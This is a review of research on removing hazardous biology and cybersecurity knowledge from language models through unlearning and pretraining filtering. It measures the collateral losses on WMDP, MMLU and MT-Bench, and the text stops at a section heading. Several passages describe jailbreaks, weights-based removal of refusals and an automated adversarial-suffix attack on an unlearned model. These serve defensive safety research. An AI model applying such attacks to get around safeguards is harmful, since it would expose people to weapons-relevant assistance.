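# What removing hazardous knowledge from language models costs in other capabilities

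## What is removed, what should stay, and how both are measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). It acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. As the model predicts tokens across a very large corpus of web pages, books and papers, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions slightly better. The model learns virology because the corpus contains virology papers and exam questions, and weights that encode their content predict such text better. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in annealing, a short final stage with more high-quality and domain-specific text.

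Some of the knowledge a model picks up this way is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. A method for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence helps a vaccine laboratory and might help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4 because, as O'Brien and colleagues recount, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place. Users can get around refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks, and anyone who can download a model's weights can train the refusals away. This is why researchers are interested in removing the knowledge itself. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a jailbroken model is of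 little use to an attacker if it lacks the hazardous knowledge.

Developers have two main ways to remove hazardous knowledge. In unlearning, they train a finished model further on two sets of text, disrupting its internal processing of the hazardous set while keeping its processing of the benign set as close as possible to what it was. In pretraining data filtering, they use a list of keywords, a small classifier or both to find documents on the unwanted subject, and delete them from the corpus before training begins. Both methods can also remove harmless knowledge, because unlearning changes weights that other subjects depend on, and a deleted document may have contained a good deal of harmless biology. The size of that loss matters because a developer facing competition may skip a safeguard that weakens its model.

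### Where the line runs

The forget domain is the knowledge a method tries to remove, and the retain domain is everything the model should keep. The retain domain includes adjacent knowledge, which is closest to the forget domain, and general ability, such as history, law, arithmetic or fluent conversation. Separating the two is useful because a method can substantially damage adjacent knowledge without affecting general ability.

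Li and colleagues illustrate the gradation with biology. The textbook fact that mitochondria power the cell is at the harmless end, and a recipe for smallpox is at the other. Expert-level virology and reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses from their sequences) are in between. They propose removing this middle band, reasoning that the recipe can't be worked out without it.

Researchers set the end of the middle band in different places. Li and colleagues think a precise method would keep introductory virology, and they report its loss as a defect of their own method. O'Brien and colleagues leave virology and medical genetics out of both their general score and their score for benign biology, because the two subjects overlap heavily with the hazardous questions. Their scores would therefore miss a loss of virology that Li and colleagues would report as damage. Cybersecurity is even harder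 to divide, because defenders need to know how attacks work. Li and colleagues therefore concentrate on offensive techniques, but they warn that removal may still hurt defenders as much as attackers. They also built a test for chemistry but did not attempt removal, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general capabilities.

### The tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has become the common measure of the forget domain. It consists of 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. An earlier release had 4,157 questions, so the oldest published scores are based on a different set. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker would proceed. The biology questions cover the steps from choosing a pathogen to building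 and testing it, and the cybersecurity questions cover those from reconnaissance to keeping control of a machine after a break-in. One biology question is about which viral vectors deliver genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a student of gene therapy would also have to learn.

Li and colleagues wrote WMDP's questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge and left out weapons recipes, because a public collection of weapons questions with answers would help an attacker. Research on making known pathogens more transmissible, for instance, is a precursor to designing new ones, so a model that lacks knowledge of the first should also lack much of the knowledge needed for the second. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and outside lawyers reviewed the set under United States export-control rules.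 A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to be of much help, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. To check this proxy, the team also tested unlearned models on a private set of more hazardous biology questions and found that the removal carried over.

The usual test of general ability is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to measure the knowledge that models acquire in pretraining. It has 14,079 four-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, which students collected from practice exams and other free online sources. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90%. In the standard set-up for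 both MMLU and WMDP, the software shows the model a question with four lettered answers and records the letter that the model rates most probable. Random guessing scores 25% on either test.

Several MMLU subjects also test adjacent knowledge. College biology, high-school biology, virology and medical genetics do this for biology, and computer security and college computer science do it for cybersecurity. These subjects make up little of the test. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists 166 virology questions, 1.2% of the total. If a model that answered half of them correctly fell to guessing, its overall MMLU score would drop by only 0.3 points, so a model can lose a neighbouring subject completely while its overall score stays nearly the same.

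Many of the virology questions are also flawed. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts recheck 100 questions from each subject and found errors in 57% of those on virology, many of them a wrong answer in the key. The figure was above 20% for college chemistry, and they estimate 6.49% for MMLU as a whole. Leading models of the time scored about 60% on all the rechecked virology questions and about 90% on the sound ones alone. These errors shrink the drop that removal studies can measure. A strong model stripped of all its virology knowledge would fall from about 60% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, whereas on sound questions it would fall from about 90%.

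Multiple-choice tests don't measure whether a model can still write, so studies of unlearning often add MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversational prompts. A second language model rates the replies from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and coherence (*SafeTuneBed*, 2025). MT-Bench can detect damage that MMLU understates. When Li and colleagues applied an older unlearning method called SCRUB to the model Zephyr-7B, the MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 51.2%, while the MT-Bench rating fell from 7.33 to 1.43. Filtering studies seldom report an equivalent figure. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold conversations, so they measured general ability with MMLU and three tests of commonsense reasoning and text comprehension.

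### Expressing a loss

Accuracies on a four-choice test start at 25%, so a raw drop in points can mislead. A more comparable figure is the share of above-chance score lost:

share lost = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before − 25%)

In an Anthropic filtering experiment, accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 points. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model was only 8.7 points above chance and lost 33% of that margin (2.9 ÷ 8.7). Dividing by the whole 33.7% would give a reduction of 9%. For a model that began at 75%, the same 2.9-point drop would be 6% of its margin above chance.

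The formula makes strong and weak models comparable and undoes much of the compression that faulty questions cause. But it is sensitive to measurement error when the starting score is low. With a denominator of only 8.7 points, a one-point error in the measured drop changes the result by 11 percentage points.

The 25% floor holds for random guessing, but a damaged model may instead give the same letter for every question. According to the counts in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, the correct answer in virology is B for 53 of the 166 questions and D for 32, so always answering B scores 32% and always answering D scores 19%. In college chemistry, always answering D scores 41%. A model that retains no knowledge of a subject can therefore score somewhat above or below 25% after removal, and a score below 25% makes the share lost exceed 100%.

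### How small a loss the tests can detect

The questions on any test are a sample of those someone could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of 50% accuracy on 164 questions, for which the standard error is 4 percentage points. The table below applies the same formula to the tests in this field. Its last column shows how far apart two models' scores must be for the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level, assuming the scores are independent.

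| Test | Questions | Standard error at 50% accuracy (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 14,079 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 1,987 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| MMLU high-school and college biology together | 454 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| MMLU virology | 166 | 3.9 | 10.8 |
| MMLU college biology | 144 | 4.2 | 11.5 |
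| MMLU computer security | 100 | 5.0 | 13.9 |

Published intervals agree with these values. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, gives 95% intervals of about ±2 points for WMDP biology and more than ±4 for WMDP chemistry. Errors are somewhat smaller when accuracy is far from 50%, but not by enough to change the conclusions.

A loss of little more than one point is detectable on the whole of MMLU, but a loss of ten points on a single subject may not be. Suppose that removal lowers a model's college biology score from 50% to 45%, which is a fifth of its above-chance score. A comparison of two independent scores on 144 questions would find a significant difference only about one time in seven. The rest of the time, a paper could truthfully report no significant drop. Such a report is weak evidence that the model lost nothing in that subject,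 and it is weakest for subjects adjacent to the removed knowledge, where a loss is most likely.

More questions would make scores more precise, and some newer tests supply them. *RippleBench* (2025) starts from the topics of the WMDP biology questions, retrieves Wikipedia articles at increasing distance from each topic, and generates five questions per article. It has about 2,600 to 2,750 questions at each of 999 distance steps, so the standard error at one step is about one point, which is small enough to trace how damage fades with distance from the forget domain. The questions are machine-made, and the correct answer is B or C in more than 80% of them, so absolute scores mean little, and differences between two models on the same questions are more reliable. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar but smaller test, with 100 generated questions just outside the hazardous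 material for biology and another 100 for cybersecurity, so scores on each set are as imprecise as those on the smallest MMLU subjects.

A paired comparison can also get more precision out of the existing tests. The models before and after removal answer identical questions, so the comparison counts only the questions whose result changed, which removes the luck of having drawn easy or hard ones. If b of the n questions went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the loss is (b − c)/n and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. For example, if 12 of the 144 college-biology questions changed to wrong and 3 changed to right, the loss is 6.3 points with a standard error of 2.7, which is statistically significant. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 5.9 points for the same data, and the loss would not be significant.

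Readers cannot do this calculation from the two accuracies alone, which is one reason *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish the pairwise differences and their standard errors next to the scores. Few published standard errors are likely to be too large. Messing (2026), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

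Pairing should help most with unlearning, because the altered model is an edited copy of the original and most of its answers stay the same. Two models pretrained separately, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, will disagree on many questions for reasons unrelated to the filter. Averaging over several saved checkpoints of each model removes some of this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives an example in which a paired difference was 1.7 times its standard error with one prediction per question, which is not significant, and 3.5 times after averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints. But no calculation based on the number of questions can measure how much a second training run from scratch would have differed from the first.

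Showing that removal does not reduce other capabilities requires an equivalence test. The evaluator sets the largest tolerable loss in advance, say two points, and then must show that the whole error interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* applies this procedure to other changes in model behaviour. For a subject with 100 questions, independent scores could not support a bound anywhere near as tight as two points.

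### Answering without knowing

Adding more questions reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for shortcuts, which are features of the answers that let a model pick the correct one without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, 21 points above the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that still used this shortcut after losing all its hazardous biology knowledge could therefore appear to have kept some of it.

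O'Brien and colleagues built two corrected versions. For the first, they gave three other language models the answer choices without the question and discarded every question that all three answered correctly. This removed 405 of the 1,273 questions and left 868. In the second version, which has 1,076 questions, the model receives the question with one candidate answer at a time. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and counts the most probable of the four as the model's choice. They removed questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. Because the model never receives the options together, it cannot compare their length or style.

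The correction matters in practice. In the same project, the team trained some filtered models on deliberately falsified biology texts, expecting their scores on hazardous biology to fall further, but the scores often rose. The false texts are very unlikely to have taught the models correct facts. The team suspects that exposure to biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting cues in the tests. If so, even the corrected tests still contain some of these cues.

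The choice of version also changes the baseline for measuring a loss. The team trained its unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on the original biology questions, and that model scored 43.0% on the 868 questions and 36.3% on the 1,076. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin above guessing was 25, 18 or 11 points on the three versions, and a 5-point fall would be a loss of 20%, 28% or 44% of that margin.

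## Unlearning in a finished model and its measured losses

The further training used for unlearning also disrupts other capabilities, and how much depends heavily on the method. Most published comparisons use Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights. On that model, some methods have lowered the above-chance part of the MMLU score by 3% and others by more than half. Among methods that change the weights, the smallest loss comes from RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP.

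### How RMU works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer passes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, to the next layer. RMU makes the activations on hazardous text unusable for later layers while trying to keep the activations on ordinary text unchanged.

RMU needs a forget set and a retain set. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the PubMed papers they had used to write WMDP's biology questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for passages on offensive techniques, had a language model rate the technical detail of each from 0 to 10, and kept those that scored 9 or more. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU never trains on the WMDP questions, but the biology papers contain many of the facts the questions test.

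Before training, the algorithm makes a frozen copy of the model. It also draws a random vector u, with entries between 0 and 1, scales it to length 1, and keeps it fixed from then on. Let h(t) be the activations of the model in training for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) the activations of the frozen copy for the same token. The training minimises a sum of two terms:

forget loss = average over tokens of hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

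retain loss = average over tokens of benign text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so each term is a squared distance. The forget loss pulls the activations on hazardous text towards the target c·u, which is unrelated to their content. The constant c sets the target's length. The retain loss penalises any change in the activations on Wikitext, and the weight α sets how much that penalty counts.

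At each step the algorithm takes a piece of hazardous text and a piece of benign text, computes both terms and adjusts the weights slightly. It alternates between biology and cybersecurity to remove both domains. It changes only the blocks that Li and colleagues regard as storing knowledge, in the chosen layer and the two before it. After searching over settings, they chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and layer 15 for Yi-34B. They tried between 150 and 500 training steps. On Yi-34B, the activations on hazardous text grew sharply in length after about 200 steps, while those on benign biology and computing text stayed about the same length.

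The first version of the paper called the method CUT. The team computed a direction from expert-like to novice-like activations and steered the model that way. Further experiments showed that the benefit came from making the activations longer and that the novice direction contributed nothing, so RMU uses a random direction. The later layers of an RMU model receive input they cannot process, and the model does not come to resemble a person who never studied virology.

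### Where the collateral damage comes from

All text passes through the edited layers, whatever its subject, and α decides how strongly RMU protects the benign part. Suppose the model could not tell a hazardous passage from a benign one and had to give both the same activations. The total loss would then be smallest at

h = h₀ + (c·u − h₀) ÷ (1 + α)

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set α to 1,200, so these activations would move only 1/1,201 of the way to the target. RMU therefore barely changes the activations for text that the model processes just as it processes Wikipedia articles, and it can remove knowledge only where the model represents hazardous text differently from the retain set. A lower α allows more movement. For Yi-34B it was 350, so the same activations would move 1/351 of the way, more than three times as far.

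Most of a model's knowledge is in neither the forget set nor the retain set. No term in the loss directly protects subjects such as pharmacology or network administration, so the effect on them depends on whether the model's activations on those subjects are closer to its activations on the hazardous papers or on Wikipedia text. The forget loss also covers every token of a hazardous paper, including the names of standard laboratory techniques and common reagents, so activations on a harmless question that uses the same words may be distorted in the same way.

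Li and colleagues did not use the obvious remedy in training, a retain set closer to the forget domain, although they had collected one of general biology papers and another of ordinary computing text. RMU worked better when the retain set's content was clearly different, because similar text tended to teach the model the removed knowledge again. They acknowledge that with Wikitext as the retain set, RMU cannot precisely separate what to remove from what to keep.

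In a side experiment, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove three harmless domains (law, economics and physics) from Zephyr-7B, with textbooks as the forget sets, and the damage depended heavily on the subject. Removing law cut accuracy on international and professional law from 56.7% to 27.8%. It also cut jurisprudence, which the team wanted to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%, a loss of 74% of the above-chance score. Removing economics cut accuracy in that subject to about the same level, from 60.2% to 27.3%, but econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. Overall MMLU dropped by 4.1 points for law, 3.6 for economics and 1.5 for physics. Part of each drop is intended, because MMLU includes questions on the removed subject.

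### What RMU and older methods cost

The table gives results from the revised version of the WMDP paper, in which Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together. The MMLU loss is given as a share of the above-chance score.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Share of MMLU lost | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | | 7.33 |
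| | LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 40% | 1.00 |
| | SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 21% | 1.43 |
| | SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 53% | 5.48 |
| | RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 3% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | Original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | | 7.65 |
| | RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 4% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | | 8.30 |
| | RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 3% | 8.17 |

RMU removed 82 to 89% of the above-chance score on hazardous biology, 79 to 84% on cybersecurity, and 3 to 4% on MMLU. If one treats the scores before and after as independent, only Yi-34B's two-point fall on MMLU exceeds the 1.2 points needed for significance. But a paired comparison could detect smaller losses, and all three models scored lower after unlearning. Yi-34B had the lowest α and lost the most, but it also differed from the others in size and in the edited layer, so α is only one possible cause.

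Virology and computer security make up less than 2% of MMLU but account for roughly a third to a half of each drop in score. The other subjects account for the remaining 0.5 to 1.3 points.

The older methods did far more damage to other capabilities and removed less hazardous knowledge. LLMU trains the model to give the forget text a low probability, with extra terms that reward random answers and preserve normal ones. SCRUB uses the original model as a teacher. It alternates between pushing the new model's predictions away from the teacher's on forget text and pulling them towards the teacher's on retain text. SSD shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget text than for the retain text.

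LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's above-chance score by 40% on MMLU but by only 11% on hazardous biology, so a large loss of general ability doesn't show that hazardous knowledge has been thoroughly removed. These results also don't show the best that the older methods could do. Li and colleagues had to adapt SCRUB and SSD, which were designed for image classifiers. They suggest that SCRUB did badly because it needs most of the training data relevant to the removal to work well. They tuned all three methods over a range of settings on Zephyr-7B and, after seeing the results, did not try them on the larger models.

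The first version of the same paper reports different numbers. In it, CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP biology, from 42.9% to 24.9% on WMDP cybersecurity, and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. Yi-34B's MMLU score fell from 72.9% to 69.0%, nearly twice the loss later reported for RMU. LLMU, SCRUB and SSD left Zephyr-7B at 45.2%, 53.7% and 41.5% on MMLU, respectively. That version's WMDP scores are based on the earlier, larger set of questions. The unmodified Zephyr-7B's MMLU score also differs by 0.4 points between the two versions, a substantial fraction of the one-point loss attributed to RMU.

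The revised text still cites MT-Bench drops of 0.13 for Zephyr-7B and 0.54 for Yi-34B, which are the CUT figures, so the two versions are easy to confuse. The revised results for RMU are drops of 0.23 for Zephyr-7B and 0.06 for Yi-34B.

### Later methods that change the weights

Many later methods build on gradient ascent. Ordinary training reduces −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, while gradient ascent increases −log p on the forget text. This has no end point, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. The updates are also strongest on text the model has already unlearned, because a given small change in p affects the loss a hundred times as much at p = 0.1% as at p = 10%. RMU's forget loss does have an end point, since it reaches zero when the activations reach c·u.

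Negative preference optimisation (NPO) corrects this by shrinking the gradient-ascent update as an answer to be forgotten becomes less probable. It multiplies the update by 2rᵝ ÷ (1 + rᵝ), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and β controls how quickly the update shrinks. The factor is 1 at the start of training. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less probable.

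*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from WMDP's) identifies another problem, which is that suppressing one answer makes others more probable, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. The increase tends to go to answers that were already probable, which are often paraphrases of the suppressed one. The paper's two methods, BS-T and BS-S, therefore suppress these alternatives as well. BS-T does this for single tokens, while BS-S has the model generate answers it is confident in and adds them to the forget set.

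They compared these methods with five others on Zephyr-7B, and included some protection for benign text when training with each method. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Method | How it works | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Share of MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 64 | 45 | 58 | |
| GradDiff | Gradient ascent on forget text, ordinary training on retain text | 27 | 28 | 43 | 45% |
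| NPO | Gradient ascent that fades as an answer becomes improbable | 27 | 30 | 44 | 42% |
| SimNPO | A simplified form of NPO | 27 | 31 | 44 | 42% |
| WGA | Gradient ascent with less weight on tokens already improbable | 27 | 30 | 48 | 30% |
| BS-T | Suppresses each target token and its likeliest alternatives | 26 | 28 | 52 | 18% |
| BS-S | Also suppresses whole answers the model is confident in | 26 | 27 | 54 | 12% |
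| RMU | Misdirects activations on forget text | 29 | 27 | 55 | 9% |

All seven methods brought hazardous knowledge close to the guessing level, so their general losses are easier to compare than those of LLMU, SCRUB and SSD. The losses still range from 3 to 15 points on MMLU. The loss of general ability therefore depends largely on the method, and is about five times as large with GradDiff as with RMU for similar removal.

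Li, Wang and colleagues consider BS-S the best compromise because it lowered the WMDP biology score further than RMU did. The difference is 3 points, less than the 3.9 needed for significance between independent scores on that test. RMU also kept one more point of MMLU. On these figures, BS-S does not clearly improve on the older RMU, at least for hazardous knowledge.

The comparison also shows that the loss from one method can vary between laboratories. RMU lost 1.0 point of MMLU on Zephyr-7B in the original experiments and about 3 in this one. The second team may have trained its version harder, since it lost about two points more on WMDP biology and one more on cybersecurity. Rounding also contributes, because these scores are whole percentages, which makes each share in the table uncertain by about three percentage points.

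A more selective approach is to find and weaken the responsible neurons. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to make claims that a trusted source does not support, and trace which neurons contribute most to those claims. They then train gates that scale these neurons down, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. The original weights stay frozen, but because the gates apply to every input, the effect is the same as shrinking the weights that read from those neurons.

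In one test they removed economics, using the harmless benchmark that accompanies WMDP, and reported 57.2% on MMLU afterwards. Accuracy on economics was 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had simply lost the subject should score close to 25% unless it strongly favoured particular answer letters, so some of the knowledge may remain and be lowering the probability of the correct answers.

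### Methods that leave the weights alone

Some unlearning methods now leave the model unchanged. They add a component that detects questions about the forget domain and intervenes only then. The knowledge stays in the weights, so this isn't true unlearning, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the component. If users can reach the model only through a company's interface, the effect on them may still be similar to that of true unlearning.

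*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD-IT, a method that intervenes on a model's activations. First, a small separate language model converts each forget document into a vector representing its topic, and an algorithm sorts the documents into clusters. The method then stores the main model's average activations on the documents in each cluster. This preparation takes 1.3 to 10.6 minutes on one graphics processor and involves no training.

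When a user asks a question, GUARD-IT compares its topic vector with the centre of each cluster. If none is similar enough, the model runs unmodified. Otherwise the method averages the stored activations of the matching clusters and removes the component that they share with benign text. It rescales the result to a typical activation length, which gives a vector v, and changes the model's activations h at one early layer to

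h′ = (h − α·v) × ‖h‖ ÷ ‖h − α·v‖

In this formula, α is the strength of the intervention, for example 0.2, and is unrelated to RMU's α. The last factor restores the activations' original length, so GUARD-IT changes only their direction, whereas RMU causes damage largely by making them longer.

On Zephyr-7B, GUARD-IT reduced the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, removing 92% of the above-chance score. MMLU fell from 58.90% to 58.05%, a loss of 3% of its above-chance score. For RMU, Turani and colleagues report 28.20% on WMDP cybersecurity and 57.50% on MMLU. If the scores are treated as independent, the two methods do not differ significantly on either test, so they may perform equally well on both.

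The gate keeps the loss of other capabilities small. In another experiment, on a model with 1 billion weights, the team applied a single vector to every input, and the measure of general usefulness fell to zero. With the gate, the model answers any question that does not trigger the gate exactly as the original model would, so the entire 0.85-point loss on MMLU must come from questions that did trigger it. On the full test, this is a net loss of about 120 correct answers to harmless exam questions.

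In *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026), a language model reads clusters of forget documents and writes a short rule for each, such as one covering requests for detailed instructions on making dangerous biological or chemical agents. When a user asks a question, the system first checks whether the question is close to any cluster. If it is, a language model reads the rules for the nearest clusters and decides whether to refuse. Pan and Wang added this second check because a harmless question can easily lie near a cluster.

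The results for ICCU are refusal rates, so they don't translate directly into accuracy. With Qwen3-14B, ICCU refused 96% of WMDP's biology questions, 94% of its cybersecurity questions and 95% of its chemistry questions, along with 3.3% of MMLU questions. The results for Llama-3-8B were similar. A simpler filter, which used a language model to judge whether a question belonged to the target domain, refused 28.4% of MMLU questions with Qwen3-14B and still let through more than half of the hazardous biology questions.

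If a model refuses 3.3% of harmless questions and would have answered three-quarters of those correctly, the loss would be about 2.5 points of MMLU, a larger drop than RMU caused in any of its original experiments. WMDP tests precursor knowledge, so a system that refuses 96% of the benchmark's biology questions will also turn away many students of gene therapy or virology.

A company that serves a model through its own interface can offset some of these losses by keeping two versions. Li and colleagues suggest giving the unlearned model to ordinary users and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The company would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend. The loss would then mainly affect legitimate users without approval.

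### Damage that MMLU does not detect

A model can do fairly well on MMLU without being able to write a sentence, because the test only requires choosing a letter. After LLMU, Zephyr-7B still scored 44.7% on MMLU, almost 20 points above guessing, but its MT-Bench rating was 1.00, the lowest possible. After SSD, it scored lower on MMLU, at 40.7%, but its MT-Bench rating was 5.48. Ranking the two methods by MMLU alone would put LLMU first, even though it destroyed the model's ability to converse.

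RMU does much better on this test. In the revised results of Li and colleagues, it lowered MT-Bench ratings by between 0.06 and 0.23 points on the ten-point scale, with one version of GPT-4 as the judge. These ratings are averages over general conversation and can hide severe damage near the forget domain. In a separate test of Yi-34B, the team used an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to make a model answer a hazardous question. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 steps. The RMU version still produced only fragments and repeated words after 2,500 steps.

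Gibberish is an acceptable answer to an attacker, but a legitimate user whose question triggers the same mechanism would be better served by a clear refusal. The attack appends nonsense to the question, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary questions produce gibberish.

Gradient ascent can cause a more complete collapse. Li, Wang and colleagues show this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. After they applied gradient ascent to a model with 1 billion weights, it answered a question about the profession of an author's parents by repeating the word "always". The usual measures of forgetting compare the output with the forbidden answer but don't test whether the output makes sense, so they were all close to zero, which counts as perfect removal.

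Results on TOFU don't translate directly to hazardous science, since facts about invented people are far easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge. But they show that collapse is common even in that easier case. Turani and colleagues used a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to be coherent. In one test on a model with 8 billion weights, GradDiff's answers to forget questions scored no more than 0.06. GUARD-IT's scores stayed above 0.80 but were still 0.06 to 0.10 lower than the original models' scores.

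MMLU also does not test requests that mix safe and unsafe content, because each question stands alone. A real user might ask about a pathogen's history, treatment and genetics in one message. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of TOFU in which each prompt asks for both material the model should have forgotten and material it should keep. Their own method scored best of those they compared, with combined scores of 0.44 after removing 5% of the authors and 0.47 after removing 10%. On separate prompts, it averaged 0.72 and 0.77. The two scores combine their components differently, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much harder mixed prompts are.

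Results in the same study suggest that single training runs can be unreliable. For gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retain text, Zhang and colleagues report a general-utility score of 0.67 after removing 1% of the authors, 0.00 after removing 5%, and 0.56 after removing 10%. Removing more authors should not do less damage, so the zero probably reflects an unstable run or badly chosen settings. Five of the ten existing methods in their comparison scored exactly zero at the 5% level. The published loss for such a method may depend as much on how well the researchers tuned it as on the method itself.

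### How old and small the tested models are

Most of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from a few old models, Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, which all date from late 2023. Li, Wang and colleagues still used Zephyr-7B to measure WMDP losses in 2025, as did Turani and colleagues in 2026. Turani and colleagues also tested newer models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families, none larger than 8 billion weights, but on TOFU's fictional authors rather than hazardous knowledge. Pan and Wang used a 2025 model with 14 billion weights for WMDP, but their method doesn't change the model itself.

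Reusing one model makes methods easier to compare, but Zephyr-7B has little hazardous knowledge to remove. It started only 19 points above guessing on WMDP cybersecurity. On biology it scored 63.7%, while GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 82.2% in the same experiments by Li and colleagues. RMU's loss of 3 to 4% was therefore measured on models with considerably less hazardous knowledge than the ones developers now worry could assist with weapons. Li and colleagues also designed RMU for models whose weights stay private, since further training on the forget text restored the removed cybersecurity knowledge.

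## Filtering whole documents before pretraining

Researchers can measure how much unlearning harms a model's other capabilities by testing the model before and after. Filtering happens before the model exists, so they have to train two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and compare them. This design, called paired pretraining, is far more expensive. Two teams published such comparisons for hazardous knowledge in August 2025, and both reported almost no loss of general ability. Their results support a more cautious conclusion. In one project, three of the four filtered models lost between 1.0 and 1.8 points on MMLU. In the other, the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge that the filter could not remove much.

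### A list of terms and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter around WMDP's forget set for biology, which contains 24,453 papers. They gave 15,231 of these papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, which extracted scientific terms that seldom occur in ordinary text. In a second pass, the same model discarded terms it classified as irrelevant to biological risk. The team then compared how often each term occurs in the hazardous papers and in general biology papers, and kept the 6,178 terms for which the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of occurrences.

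The filter searches every document for these terms. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays in the corpus without further checks. This happened with 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the annealing documents. The rest can go on to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that estimates the probability that a text contains hazardous knowledge. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, which included hazardous and general biology papers, machine-written versions of such papers as lectures, articles and exams, and ordinary web pages. The classifier reads long documents in pieces, and the filter deletes the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold.

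Developers can also skip the classifier and delete every document that contains two or more of the terms. O'Brien and colleagues' "strong filter" does this for both the pretraining and annealing data. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Their "weak filter" treats the pretraining data the same way but adds the classifier for the annealing data, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

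Filtering shrinks the corpus, and a model trained on less text usually learns less. To keep the comparison fair, the team trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on a small part of their corpus twice. For the weak filter, the team also replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with others that contained the listed terms but had passed the classifier. This kept the proportion of scientific text about the same.

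### How much harmless text the filter deletes

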